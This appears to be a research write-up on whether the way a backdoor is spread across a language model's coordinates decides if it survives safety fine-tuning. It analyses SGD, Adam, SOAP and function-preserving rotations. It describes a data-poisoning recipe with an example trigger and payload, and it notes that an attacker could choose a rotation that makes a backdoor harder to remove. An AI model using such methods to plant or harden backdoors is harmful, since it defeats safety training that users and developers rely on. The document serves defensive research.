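# Testing whether neuron alignment determines backdoor survival by rotating model parameters

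## Backdoors, safety fine-tuning and the idea of neuron alignment

A backdoor is a behaviour that a trained neural network shows only when its input contains a particular pattern. The network otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. An attacker can plant one by adding altered examples to the training data or by editing the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. To remove unwanted behaviour, developers usually train the network further on examples of good behaviour, which is called safety fine-tuning. This removes some backdoors but not others, as Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) showed for large language models, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict which ones will survive.

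How a backdoor's mechanism is distributed across a network's internal numbers might affect how well it survives safety fine-tuning. Suppose two networks give identical outputs on every input, and each detects the backdoor's pattern by adding a signal to a long list of numbers that passes from layer to layer. The signal sits in a single entry of the list in one network and is spread thinly across thousands of entries in the other. If an engineer then gives both networks the same safety fine-tuning, with the same examples in the same order, does the backdoor fade equally fast in both?

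If the second network is a rotated copy of the first and the engineer uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training method, the answer is provably yes. But most language models are trained with another method, Adam, for which the answer is unknown.

### A harmless example

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted eight mild backdoors in language models with one to eight billion weights. One of them makes a model write "MY NAME IS BOB" whenever the words "Toska Meraki Tartle" appear. Those words are the trigger, the input pattern that activates the backdoor. The sentence about Bob is the payload, the behavior that the trigger produces. To plant this backdoor, the team cut off passages of ordinary web text after 25 to 50 words and replaced the rest with the trigger and the payload. About one in a hundred training examples contained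 this backdoor, and fifty training steps were generally enough to make it reliable.

Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Bouger and colleagues measured it by adding the trigger to 1,000 fresh passages, letting the model write 25 more tokens (words or pieces of words) and searching the result for the exact payload sentence.

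People who fine-tune a model for safety rarely know the trigger, if there is one, so "safety fine-tuning" here means further training on good behaviour with no trigger in the data, unless stated otherwise. When Bouger and colleagues trained on text that contained a trigger followed by a normal continuation, twenty steps were more than enough to suppress that backdoor. A control run on clean text did not change the attack success rates, but it was short and used general web text, so it was a weak test of training without triggers. Heavier training can do more. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes replications in which training on trigger-free examples of helpful answers mostly removed a similar fixed-phrase backdoor from one version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

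Survival is how much of the backdoor remains after a stated amount of safety fine-tuning. The model's capabilities after fine-tuning also matter, because wrecking a model can bring the attack success rate to zero. The replication team therefore counted a backdoor as removed only if the model had not become substantially worse at tests of general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics.

### How SGD and Adam change the weights

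At each training step, the computer runs a small batch of examples through the network and measures the network's errors with a single number, the loss. It then calculates the gradient, which lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if only that weight increased. The optimiser is the rule that turns the gradient into a change in the weights.

SGD has the shortest rule. Write $\theta_{t-1}$ for the weights before step $t$ and $g_t$ for the gradient there. Then

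$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, g_t .$$

The minus sign moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate $\eta$ scales the size of the step. A weight whose gradient is a hundred times larger than another's moves a hundred times further.

Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, keeps two running averages for every weight:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2 .$$

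The first moment $m_t$ averages recent gradients, which reduces the noise from individual batches because gradients of opposite sign cancel. The second moment $v_t$ averages the squares of recent gradients, so it tracks their size regardless of sign. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how far back each average reaches. Kingma and Ba suggest $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, so the second moment reaches much further back than the first.

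Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam scales them up before using them:

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} .$$

At the first step, for instance, $m_1$ is only a tenth of the gradient, and dividing by $1 - 0.9$ restores it to full size. The small constant $\epsilon$, by default $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero. It also shrinks the steps of any weight whose gradients are as small as $\epsilon$. The learning rate $\eta$, by default 0.001, is roughly the largest distance that a weight can move in one step, so its meaning is more direct than in SGD.

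Suppose one weight has a steady gradient of 1, another has a steady gradient of 0.01, and the learning rate is 0.001. SGD moves the first by 0.001 per step and the second by 0.00001. Adam moves both by about 0.001, because dividing by the square root of $\hat v_t$ cancels the size of the gradient. A weight moves more slowly under Adam when its gradient is inconsistent. If the gradient keeps changing sign from batch to batch, its first moment stays near zero but its second moment does not, so the weight hardly moves.

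Adam applies every operation, including the squaring, to each stored number separately, so its path depends on the axes in which the weights are written.

### Vectors, axes and rotations

An arrow drawn on paper, five centimetres long and pointing east, is a vector. Describing it in numbers takes a pair of axes, which together form a basis. With one axis pointing east and the other north, the arrow's coordinates are (5, 0). Turning the axes anticlockwise by about 37 degrees, without moving the arrow, changes its coordinates to (4, −3). The arrow still points east and has the same length, since 4² + 3² = 5², but it now has two nonzero coordinates instead of one.

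The same thing works with thousands of coordinates. A rotation is then a square table of numbers, a matrix $Q$, that preserves lengths and angles and can be undone by multiplying by its transpose $Q^\top$. (Such matrices are called orthogonal, and strictly they include mirror images as well.) Suppose one part of a network writes a vector by multiplying its input by a matrix $A$, and a later part reads that vector by multiplying it by $B$. If we replace $A$ with $QA$ and $B$ with $BQ^\top$, the vector passed between them is rotated, but the output stays the same because $BQ^\top QA = BA$. A function-preserving rotation makes this kind of change consistently throughout the network.

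In practice, too, rotating a model's parameters leaves its performance almost unchanged. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, randomly rotated a language model with 200 million weights, after adjusting one normalising step that would otherwise have depended on the axes. The model's loss changed by a tiny amount, much less than the difference between two training runs from different random starts.

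A trigger produces a signal inside the network along some direction, which can be written as a unit vector in a space of $d$ coordinates. The trigger is neuron-aligned if one or a few coordinates account for nearly all of the vector's length, and distributed if the vector has small components on many coordinates. The total strength is the same in both cases. A random direction is distributed, with components of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. In the model that Elhage and colleagues used, $d$ was 1,280, so each component would be about 0.028. Alignment is a matter of degree, and a trigger can fall anywhere between the two extremes.

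Alignment in this sense depends on the coordinates used to write the network down, so two networks with identical behaviour can differ in it completely. It also affects how the backdoor is laid out in the weights, which the optimiser changes. If the trigger's signal lies on coordinate 7, the weights that write it are all in row 7 of one matrix, and the weights that read it are all in column 7 of another. If the signal is distributed across all the coordinates, every row and column contributes a little to writing or reading it, and the same weights also serve the network's other functions.

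*Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, by Caples and Neuhaus, describes two copies of a network that compute the same function at the start and train on the same data in the same order. One copy has its parameters rotated before training. Reversing the rotation after training makes the two copies match under SGD, but not under Adam. This does not settle whether neuron alignment determines backdoor survival, because two networks can differ in many weights and still lose a backdoor at the same rate.

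### Residual-stream coordinates and MLP neurons

The language models in question are transformers, and a transformer has two rather different kinds of coordinate in which a trigger might lie.

The residual stream is the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Layers read and write only through matrices, so the network's design gives no coordinate of the stream a special role, and one can rotate the whole stream as described above. Elhage and colleagues therefore say that the stream should have no privileged basis, that is, no basis whose axes behave differently from random directions. In real models, however, a few coordinates reach far larger values than the rest, and Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed this to the Adam optimizer.

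MLP neurons are the hidden units in a transformer's feed-forward blocks (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron), and each passes through its own nonlinearity. A common nonlinearity replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If it is applied to the arrow from the sheet of paper, (5, 0) in the original axes stays the same, but (4, −3) in the turned axes becomes (4, 0), a shorter arrow that points in a different direction. A general rotation across MLP neurons therefore changes what the network computes, so the neuron basis is privileged by construction. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* explains that nonlinearities that act neuron by neuron encourage a network to represent each feature of its input with a separate neuron, though some features have to share when there are more features than neurons.

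A "neuron-aligned" trigger can be aligned with a single coordinate of the residual stream or with a single MLP neuron, and the two cases need different experiments. In the residual stream, a function-preserving rotation can turn an aligned trigger into a distributed one. Such a rotation cannot do this among MLP neurons, so comparing aligned and distributed triggers there requires building two different networks.

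### Why the answer matters

If neuron alignment does affect whether backdoors survive fine-tuning with Adam, developers would have an easy way to help remove them. They could rotate a network before fine-tuning it, or replace Adam with an optimiser whose updates don't depend on the choice of axes, without knowing the trigger or even whether one exists. An attacker could also use rotation to publish a backdoored network in whichever basis made the backdoor hardest to remove.

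The choice of optimiser already seems to matter in related problems. In *Downgrade to Upgrade*, Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to forget particular books and news articles, then compressed the weights to four bits each, which tends to bring forgotten text back. Less of it came back when the models had been trained to forget with a cruder version of Adam, which keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, than with Adam itself. This comparison gives little evidence about the role of axes, because both optimisers treat every coordinate separately. Lang and colleagues instead attribute the result to the noisier updates of cruder optimisers, which they say lead to solutions that are harder to disturb.

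*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* found that, in a 70-billion-parameter model, training on examples of good behaviour mostly removed a backdoor planted with Adam but failed to remove the same backdoor planted with SOAP, an optimiser that runs Adam in a rotated set of axes. This suggests that neuron alignment might affect whether a backdoor survives, but the comparison covers only one payload in one model, and SOAP may have changed much besides the trigger's alignment.

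Researchers plant backdoors as stand-ins for unwanted behaviour that might arise by itself in ordinary training, and they test removal methods on them. But a backdoor planted in fifty steps on doctored text may well be arranged differently across the model's neurons from a behaviour that formed over months of training. If the arrangement affects whether a behaviour survives fine-tuning, a removal method that works on planted backdoors could fail on the behaviours people worry about, or the reverse. If it has no effect, there is one less reason to distrust tests on planted backdoors.

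Whether a concentrated or a distributed circuit lasts longer is hard to guess, because it can depend on how the network is damaged. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares small networks that solve the same arithmetic task, some with a circuit concentrated in a few neurons and some with an evenly distributed one. The distributed circuit held up better when the experimenters deleted neurons at random, and its advantage was larger when they deleted the strongest neurons first. When they deleted the weakest first, the concentrated circuit did better, keeping its accuracy above 90% until 62% of its neurons were gone, compared with 20% for the distributed circuit. Fine-tuning changes every weight slightly instead of deleting neurons, so experiments are needed to find out which arrangement it favours.

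Two experiments could test whether neuron alignment determines backdoor survival. The rotation test applies the same safety fine-tuning to a backdoored network and a rotated copy of it, once with Adam and once with a rotation-equivariant optimiser (one whose training path rotates when the starting weights do), and compares how much of the backdoor survives in each. The planting test builds a trigger into a single neuron of one network and an equally strong trigger across many neurons of another, then fine-tunes both networks in the same way.

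As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run either experiment on a backdoor. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained rotated twins with Adam and with other optimisers, but the networks had no backdoors. The closest work to the planting test is *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026), which confined backdoors to chosen units of a small add-on to a language model. It tested whether a search method could find those units, but did not compare how long concentrated and spread-out triggers survive fine-tuning.

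## Theory: why a trigger's coordinates matter to Adam and not to SGD

A function-preserving rotation changes the parameter values that store a backdoor but not the backdoor's behaviour. Whether this change affects later fine-tuning depends on whether the optimiser is rotation-equivariant, which we can check from its update rule without training a network.

### Why SGD treats both twins alike

An optimiser is rotation-equivariant if rotating the starting weights rotates the whole training path with them. Xie, Mohamadi and Li (2024), in *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity*, require this to hold for every rotation, starting point and sequence of batches, with the same learning rate and other settings in both runs.

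Write $\theta$ for all the network's weights in one long list, $Q$ for a function-preserving rotation of that list, and $L$ for the loss on a batch. The rotation never changes an output, so $L(Q\theta) = L(\theta)$ for every $\theta$. The proof for SGD then takes three lines:

1. Differentiating both sides gives $Q^\top \nabla L(Q\theta) = \nabla L(\theta)$, so $\nabla L(Q\theta) = Q\,\nabla L(\theta)$.
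2. One SGD step from $Q\theta_0$ therefore ends at $Q\theta_0 - \eta\, Q\nabla L(\theta_0) = Q\theta_1$.
3. Repeating the argument from $Q\theta_1$ puts the rotated copy at $Q\theta_t$ after every step $t$.

Since $Q\theta_t$ and $\theta_t$ compute the same function, the twins have the same attack success rate after any amount of SGD fine-tuning. The proof doesn't use the backdoor, so it holds for every trigger, aligned or distributed. It assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding will make real twins differ slightly. Any larger difference between SGD twins points to a mistake in the experiment.

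*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Zhang, Maes and colleagues, 2024) proves that SGD remains rotation-equivariant with momentum, which replaces the current gradient with a running average of recent ones. Each past gradient rotates with the parameters, so their weighted sum does too. Weight decay also preserves equivariance because it shrinks every weight by the same factor at each step.

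### Where the proof fails for Adam

The first line of the proof concerns only the loss, so it also holds for Adam. The second line fails because Adam's second moment uses the square of each gradient entry, and the result depends on whether we square or rotate first. For example, rotating the gradient (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), and squaring each entry then gives (0.5, 0.5). Squaring first leaves (1, 0) unchanged, and rotating then gives (0.71, 0.71).

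Converting the stored second moments cannot repair this, because squaring discards the signs of the gradient's entries. The squares (0.5, 0.5) could have come from the gradient (0.71, 0.71) or from (0.71, −0.71). Undoing the rotation turns these two gradients into (1, 0) and (0, −1), whose squares differ.

Two kinds of rotation are exceptions. Reordering the coordinates reorders the squares in the same way, so Adam's steps follow the new order. Flipping the sign of a coordinate leaves its square unchanged and reverses its first moment, so the step reverses too. Adam is therefore equivariant to any combination of reorderings and sign flips. Singh confirmed that such a change does not affect Adam, while a rotation of the same size does. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about sign flips and rotations. An aligned trigger stays aligned under both exceptions because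 it still lies along a single coordinate.

The exceptions also limit what we can learn from equivariance about MLP neurons. In *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design*, Lau and Su (2026) note that reordering is the only symmetry of the neurons in a SwiGLU block, a feed-forward design common in recent language models. Adam is equivariant to reordering, so it breaks no symmetry there. Aligned and distributed triggers among MLP neurons belong to different networks, so their survival could differ even under SGD.

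### Sorting the optimisers

Singh gives a complete test for memoryless rules, which use only the current gradient. Arrange the gradient of one weight matrix as a table $G$, and suppose that the rotation turns it into $GQ$. A memoryless update $\Phi$ is equivariant, meaning that $\Phi(GQ) = \Phi(G)Q$ for every $Q$, exactly when it has the form

$$\Phi(G) = H(GG^\top)\,G ,$$

where $H$ is any matrix computed from $GG^\top$ alone. One direction is easy to see. The rotation cancels in $GQ(GQ)^\top = GQQ^\top G^\top = GG^\top$, so $H$ stays the same and the update simply picks up the factor $Q$. SGD fits the form with $H$ equal to the identity matrix. A rule that applies the same nonlinear function to every entry, such as keeping only the sign, never fits it.

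For optimisers with memory, we must also check that the stored quantities rotate consistently. Singh's proofs for these cases and the argument for SOAP below give the following classification of optimisers.

| Optimiser | What it does to the gradient | Rotation-equivariant? |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, with or without momentum | Multiplies every entry by the same number | Yes |
| Scalar-Adam | Divides every entry by one shared running average of gradient size | Yes |
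| Muon | Equalises how strongly the averaged gradient matrix stretches its principal directions | Yes |
| Shampoo | Multiplies the gradient on both sides by inverse roots of accumulated $GG^\top$ and $G^\top G$ | Yes |
| SOAP | Runs Adam in axes computed from the gradients | Yes, with exceptions |
| Adam, RMSProp | Divide each entry by a running average of its own size | No |
| Lion | Keeps only the sign of each entry of an averaged gradient | No |
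| Adafactor | Approximates Adam's second moments from row and column averages | No |

Xie and colleagues prove the same result for scalar-Adam, which they call AdaSGD. However, a training run labelled with one optimiser's name can also use others, because engineers often combine them. In one of Lau and Su's baselines, for instance, AdamW (Adam with weight decay) trains the matrices that convert words to vectors and back, while another method trains the rest. Rotating the residual stream rotates those word matrices too, so a Muon run with this arrangement would not be equivariant as a whole.

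*SOAP* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) is harder to analyze because it contains Adam. For each weight matrix with gradient $G$, it keeps running averages of $GG^\top$ and $G^\top G$ and computes their eigenvectors, $Q_L$ and $Q_R$. It converts the gradient to $Q_L^\top G\,Q_R$, applies Adam's division to each entry, and converts the result back.

Now suppose that a function-preserving rotation $R$ turns $G$ into $RG$. The average of $GG^\top$ becomes $R(GG^\top)R^\top$, and its eigenvectors become $RQ_L$. The converted gradient is then

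$$(RQ_L)^\top R\,G\,Q_R = Q_L^\top G\,Q_R ,$$

the same numbers as before. Adam's division gives the same answer in both copies, and converting back restores the factor $R$. SOAP is therefore equivariant even though Adam is not. *ARO* (2026) expresses SOAP and Muon in one shared form, in which the optimiser rotates the gradient, applies a simpler rule and rotates back. The stored axes drop out because the optimiser's own axes turn with the gradient.

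DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, prove equivariance for Shampoo and extend it to SOAP, provided that the optimiser computes its axes at the first iteration. After that, occasional updates are enough. If two eigenvalues are equal, the eigenvectors are not unique and the twins may use different ones, though DePavia and colleagues expect this to be rare with real data.

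Vyas and colleagues' implementation computes the axes at the first iteration, with two exceptions to save time and memory. First, it uses ordinary AdamW for one-dimensional parameters, such as the constants that a layer adds to its output. Where those constants go into the residual stream, they rotate with it, and using AdamW on them breaks equivariance. Second, it leaves very large dimensions unrotated. For a language model's word matrices, the large dimension is the vocabulary, which a residual-stream rotation does not change, so this exception should be harmless.

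*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports that a backdoor planted with SOAP in a 70-billion-parameter model resisted removal. SOAP's steps hardly depend on the axes in which the weights are stored, so any neuron alignment this backdoor had should have come from the pretrained model and the data.

Comparing Adam with SGD is a poor way to measure the effect of axes, because Adam also gives different weights different step sizes. Singh separated the two properties in a task of recovering a hidden 40-by-40 matrix from incomplete measurements. Adam's error was 0.570 and scalar-Adam's was 0.201. Sharing step sizes along each row, which restores equivariance but leaves some inequality between step sizes, reduced Adam's error to 0.461. By this measure, the dependence on axes accounted for about 30% of the gap between Adam and scalar-Adam. Twins that both train with Adam avoid the problem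 because they differ only in their axes.

### How one step changes the backdoor

The trigger loss $T(\theta)$ is the network's average loss on triggered inputs when the payload counts as the correct output. It is low while the backdoor works and rises as the backdoor fades. The gradient of the trigger loss is $h$, and the gradient of the safety fine-tuning loss is $g$. The optimiser moves the weights by $-\eta P g$, where the preconditioner $P$ is a matrix that rescales the gradient.

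For a small step, the change in any smooth function is the inner product of its gradient with the movement (the sum of the products of matching entries). The trigger loss therefore changes by

$$T(\theta - \eta P g) - T(\theta) \;\approx\; -\eta\, h^\top P g .$$

The backdoor weakens when $h^\top P g$ is negative, meaning that the safety step moves the weights in a direction that makes the payload less likely, even though no triggered input appears in the data. The approximation omits a remainder that grows with the square of the step. Under the kind of smoothness Xie and colleagues assume, the remainder in Adam's first step is at most $\tfrac12 H\eta^2$, where $H$ limits how fast the gradient of the trigger loss can change.

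For SGD, $P$ is the identity. Rotating the network turns $h$ into $Qh$ and $g$ into $Qg$, and the rotation cancels:

$$(Qh)^\top (Qg) = h^\top Q^\top Q\, g = h^\top g .$$

For Adam's first step, $P$ has the entries $1/(|g_i| + \epsilon)$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the rotated copy those entries become $1/(|(Qg)_i| + \epsilon)$. Calling the new diagonal matrix $\tilde P$, the inner product is

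$$(Qh)^\top \tilde P\,(Qg) = h^\top \big(Q^\top \tilde P\, Q\big)\, g ,$$

and $Q^\top \tilde P Q$ generally has nonzero entries off the diagonal. A gradient on weights that have nothing to do with the trigger can then move the weights that carry it.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (2024), used a similar inner product to explain why backdoors in image classifiers survive training on clean images. If clean training moves the weights at right angles to the backdoor's gradient, then to first order the network's output on triggered images does not change. They trained a small classifier on a patch trigger and then on clean images alone for 100 epochs (passes through the data). The attack success rate stayed at 100%, and the measured angle between the backdoor and clean gradients was about 71 degrees after the backdoor training and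 73 after the clean training. They count angles of about 70 degrees as nearly orthogonal, which is generous, since the cosine of 71 degrees is 0.33.

A rotation preserves the angle between $h$ and $g$, so this explanation applies equally to both SGD twins. Adam's effect on the backdoor depends on the angle between $h$ and $Pg$, which the rotation can change. So if the two gradients are at exact right angles, a small SGD step won't weaken the backdoor, but an Adam step may.

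### A two-weight example

In this hypothetical example, a network has one clean weight, which is used for ordinary tasks, and one trigger weight, which carries the backdoor. Lowering the trigger weight weakens the backdoor. The learning rate is 0.1, and the safety gradient is 1 on the clean weight and 0.01 on the trigger weight.

SGD lowers the trigger weight by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Adam's first step divides each gradient entry by its own size, which gives (1, 1) if $\epsilon$ is negligible. Adam therefore lowers the trigger weight by 0.1, 100 times as much as SGD does.

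Rotating the two weights by 45 degrees spreads the trigger equally over both stored numbers and changes the gradient to (0.700, 0.714). Both entries are positive, so Adam's division again gives (1, 1). Undoing the rotation turns this into (1.414, 0). The clean weight therefore falls by 0.141, and the trigger weight, which took a full step when the trigger was aligned, does not move.

The result reverses if the safety gradient on the trigger weight is exactly 0. Without a rotation, Adam doesn't change that weight. After a 30-degree rotation, the gradient (1, 0) becomes (0.866, 0.5), Adam's division gives (1, 1), and undoing the rotation gives (1.366, 0.366). The trigger weight falls by about 0.037, even though its gradient was 0 before the rotation.

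| First-step movement of the trigger weight | Gradient 0.01, no rotation | Gradient 0.01, 45° rotation | Gradient 0, no rotation | Gradient 0, 30° rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Scalar-Adam | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | 0 | 0 |
| Adam | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.037 |

The direction of the last movement also depends on the arbitrary choice of which way to rotate. If the 30-degree rotation goes the other way, the gradient becomes (0.866, −0.5), and the trigger weight rises by 0.037, which strengthens the backdoor.

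Larger networks behave less erratically. When a random rotation mixes $d$ weights, with $d$ in the thousands, the result depends on $r$, the ratio of the gradient on one trigger weight to the root-mean-square gradient among those weights. Adam's first step after the rotation moves the trigger weight by about $0.8\,r\,\eta$ on average over all rotations, because a random rotation makes Adam's step point roughly along the gradient, as SGD's does. Each rotation adds a deviation of about $0.6\,\eta$, which can be positive or negative. Without the rotation, the trigger weight moves by $\eta$ for any $r$ above zero, as long as the gradient is much larger than $\epsilon$.

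On this calculation, a trigger weight with a weak but nonzero safety gradient moves further when the trigger is aligned, and a trigger weight with no safety gradient moves further when the trigger is distributed. Measurements in the language model GPT-2 fit the idea that rotation evens out the step sizes. Zhang, Maes and colleagues found that Adam's second moments were closer together after training in randomly rotated coordinates, so the effective learning rates varied less from weight to weight.

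### What changes over many steps

After the first step, Adam's second moment combines many gradients, and batch noise starts to matter. If a weight's gradient has average $\mu$ and varies from batch to batch with standard deviation $\sigma$, Adam moves it at an average speed of roughly $\eta\,\mu/\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2}$. In the example, noise of 0.1 on the trigger weight's gradient of 0.01 would cut Adam's average movement from 0.1 per step to 0.01. SGD's average movement would remain 0.001, so Adam would move the trigger weight ten times as fast as SGD instead of a hundred times.

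Noise can also damage a trigger whose average safety gradient is zero. Adam's division by the second moment enlarges weak noise as much as a weak signal, so the weight wanders. After $n$ steps it has typically moved about $\eta\sqrt n$, compared with $\eta n$ for a weight with a steady gradient. Momentum smooths the wandering from step to step but hardly reduces the net movement. *Dead Directions* (2026) describes the same effect in directions where the loss is exactly flat, with Adam amplifying the noise well above its level under SGD. A trigger's weights may lie in nearly flat directions of the safety loss, since clean inputs barely use them.

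The constant $\epsilon$ limits this amplification. When a gradient entry is much smaller than $\epsilon$, Adam's step is close to $\eta g/\epsilon$, which is the step SGD would take with learning rate $\eta/\epsilon$. In the two-weight example with a negligible $\epsilon$, Adam's first step moves the trigger weight by 0.1 without the rotation and by 0 after the 45-degree rotation. With $\epsilon = 1$, it would move the weight by 0.0010 and 0.0003 respectively. DePavia and colleagues found that raising $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to 3 made Adam's results follow a rotation more closely, though not exactly. Fine-tuning with an unusually large $\epsilon$ could therefore hide an effect that the default setting would reveal.

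A smaller learning rate reduces the discrepancy at each step but requires more steps to cover the same distance, so it may not reduce the total. Singh tested this by filling in missing entries of hyperspectral images (images with many colour bands) at learning rates from 0.003 down to 0.000001. As the learning rate fell, Scalar-Adam's solution moved steadily towards that of gradient descent, which is SGD using all the data at every step. Adam's solution stopped getting closer while its distance from the gradient-descent solution was still roughly 500 to 6,000 times the distance between two gradient-descent runs with different learning rates. These were small factored models, but the result makes it unlikely that small learning rates alone would remove Adam's dependence on axes.

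The accumulated difference can change what a network learns. DePavia and colleagues studied small networks with one hidden layer that had to separate two classes of points on a plane. One class formed two clusters and the other formed one, so the best boundary between them was curved. Adam found a curved boundary close to the best one, while gradient descent found a straight one. After they rotated the data by about 5.6 degrees, Adam also found a straight boundary, which was worse than gradient descent's.

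The cause resembles the two-weight example. DePavia and colleagues proved their result for a simplified Adam that keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. Under their conditions on the data, rotation gives both entries of each neuron's gradient the same sign at every step, so every neuron's weights move along a diagonal of the stored axes, whatever the angle of rotation. The proof depends on a loss that keeps pushing in the same direction however well the network already performs, so it does not directly apply to fine-tuning a language model.

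### Three rival predictions

Theory therefore predicts that the weights of Adam twins will diverge, but not which twin will keep its backdoor longer. Three outcomes are plausible, each under a different condition.

**Alignment can make the trigger fade faster.** Suppose that clean data puts a weak but steady gradient on the trigger's weights, in the direction that weakens the backdoor. If the trigger is aligned, those weights do little else, and Adam scales the weak gradient up to full steps. If the trigger is distributed, the same weights also receive much stronger clean gradients, which determine the second moments and usually the sign of the step. The aligned trigger should then fade first. The gradient has to be steady because batch noise slows Adam's movement. If the safety data happens to favour the payload slightly, Adam will strengthen the aligned trigger instead.

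**Alignment protects the trigger.** Suppose instead that the trigger's weights receive no gradient from clean data. This can happen in an MLP neuron whose nonlinearity outputs exactly zero unless the trigger is present, and researchers have reported trigger neurons that are inactive on clean inputs. Adam changes such weights only through weight decay, while the weights of a distributed trigger move whenever the clean function changes. Those movements can go in either direction, but their effects on the backdoor need not cancel. If planting the backdoor brought the trigger loss to a minimum, movement in either direction raises it, so the distributed trigger should fade first.

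Gradients are less likely to be exactly zero in the residual stream, where no nonlinearity acts on single coordinates, and in networks whose neurons have smooth nonlinearities. A weight assumed to be dormant may receive a tiny gradient there, which Adam will enlarge unless it is below about $10^{-8}$, the default $\epsilon$. This could expose a trigger that an exact zero would have protected.

**The difference between the twins could disappear.** This is clearest when the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that, for such strongly convex losses, enough SGD fine-tuning on clean data brings a backdoored model as close as desired to the clean solution. If Adam also converges to the lowest point, the twins end up computing the same function, even if they took different paths. The theorem doesn't cover deep networks,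 whose losses have many low points. The difference could still be too small to detect there if clean gradients on the trigger's weights are about as large as those on other weights, because Adam then has little to amplify or suppress. It could also be too small if batch noise dominates both twins' steps, or if the pretrained model's trigger is already spread over many coordinates before rotation.

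## Which rotations leave a network's behaviour unchanged

The SGD proof applies to any orthogonal change of weights that leaves every output unchanged. A transformer allows such a change wherever one matrix produces a vector, another matrix uses it, and nothing in between acts on coordinates individually. This holds in the residual stream and inside attention heads and LoRA adapters (small trainable add-ons), but not among MLP neurons.

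### The residual stream

Write $h$ for the residual-stream vector at one token, with $d$ coordinates. The matrices that write to it are the embedding matrix $E$, which turns each token into a vector, and the last matrix of every attention and feed-forward block. The first matrices of those blocks read from it, and so does the output head, which turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token. For any orthogonal $Q$, make these replacements throughout the network, where $b$ is a constant that a block adds to its output:

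$$E \mapsto QE, \qquad W_{\text{write}} \mapsto Q\,W_{\text{write}}, \qquad b_{\text{write}} \mapsto Q\,b_{\text{write}}, \qquad W_{\text{read}} \mapsto W_{\text{read}}\,Q^\top .$$

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, a method for compressing language models, proved that the new network computes the same function. Their proof requires the normalising step before each block to be plain RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size:

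$$N(h) = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\lVert h\rVert^2/d + \epsilon}} .$$

The proof follows a token through the network:

1. The embedding now produces $Qh$ instead of $h$.
2. A rotation preserves length, so $N(Qh) = Q\,N(h)$.
3. The reading matrix computes $W_{\text{read}}Q^\top Q\,N(h) = W_{\text{read}}N(h)$. Everything inside the block, including its nonlinearities, therefore works on the same numbers as before.
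4. The block's output $z$ enters the stream as $Qz$, and $Qh + Qz = Q(h+z)$.
5. After the last block, the output head cancels $Q$ in the same way as the other reading matrices.

The addition in step 4 forces every layer to share one $Q$. *SliceGPT* uses a different rotation for each block, so it has to add a matrix to the path around each block to convert between rotations.

Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, applied the construction to Llama-2 models with up to 70 billion weights to store them at lower precision. They used a randomised Hadamard matrix, whose entries differ only in sign. With 4,096 coordinates, each entry is 1/64 or −1/64, so the rotation spreads a signal on one coordinate equally across all 4,096. This suits the rotation test because a trigger aligned with one coordinate becomes fully distributed. The rotation also spreads out every other signal in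 the stream. In the 7-billion-weight model, the extreme values on a few coordinates disappeared after the rotation.

### Gains, mean subtraction and tied embeddings

In most real models, RMSNorm also multiplies each normalised coordinate by its own learned gain, so the reading matrix receives $\text{diag}(\gamma)N(h)$, where $\text{diag}(\gamma)$ is the diagonal matrix of gains. A rotation mixes coordinates that the gains then scale by different amounts, so it changes the output. Folding the gains into the reading matrix before rotating prevents this. It replaces $W_{\text{read}}$ with $W_{\text{read}}\,\text{diag}(\gamma)$ and sets every gain to 1.

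Once the gains are folded into the weight matrices, they must stay at 1 during fine-tuning. If training adjusts them separately, the gain on coordinate 7 scales one set of signals in the original network and a different mixture in the rotated copy, so the two networks' behaviour diverges even under SGD. A single gain shared by all coordinates can still be trained, because multiplying by one number commutes with any rotation. Folding also changes how a network trains, because training now updates one matrix instead of a matrix and a separate set of gains, so the rotated and unrotated copies should both be made from the folded network.

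The gains can't be folded into a later matrix if the normalising step comes after a block, just before the block's output joins the stream. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that the gains then act on the stream itself, and a rotation preserves the network's function only if all the gains are equal.

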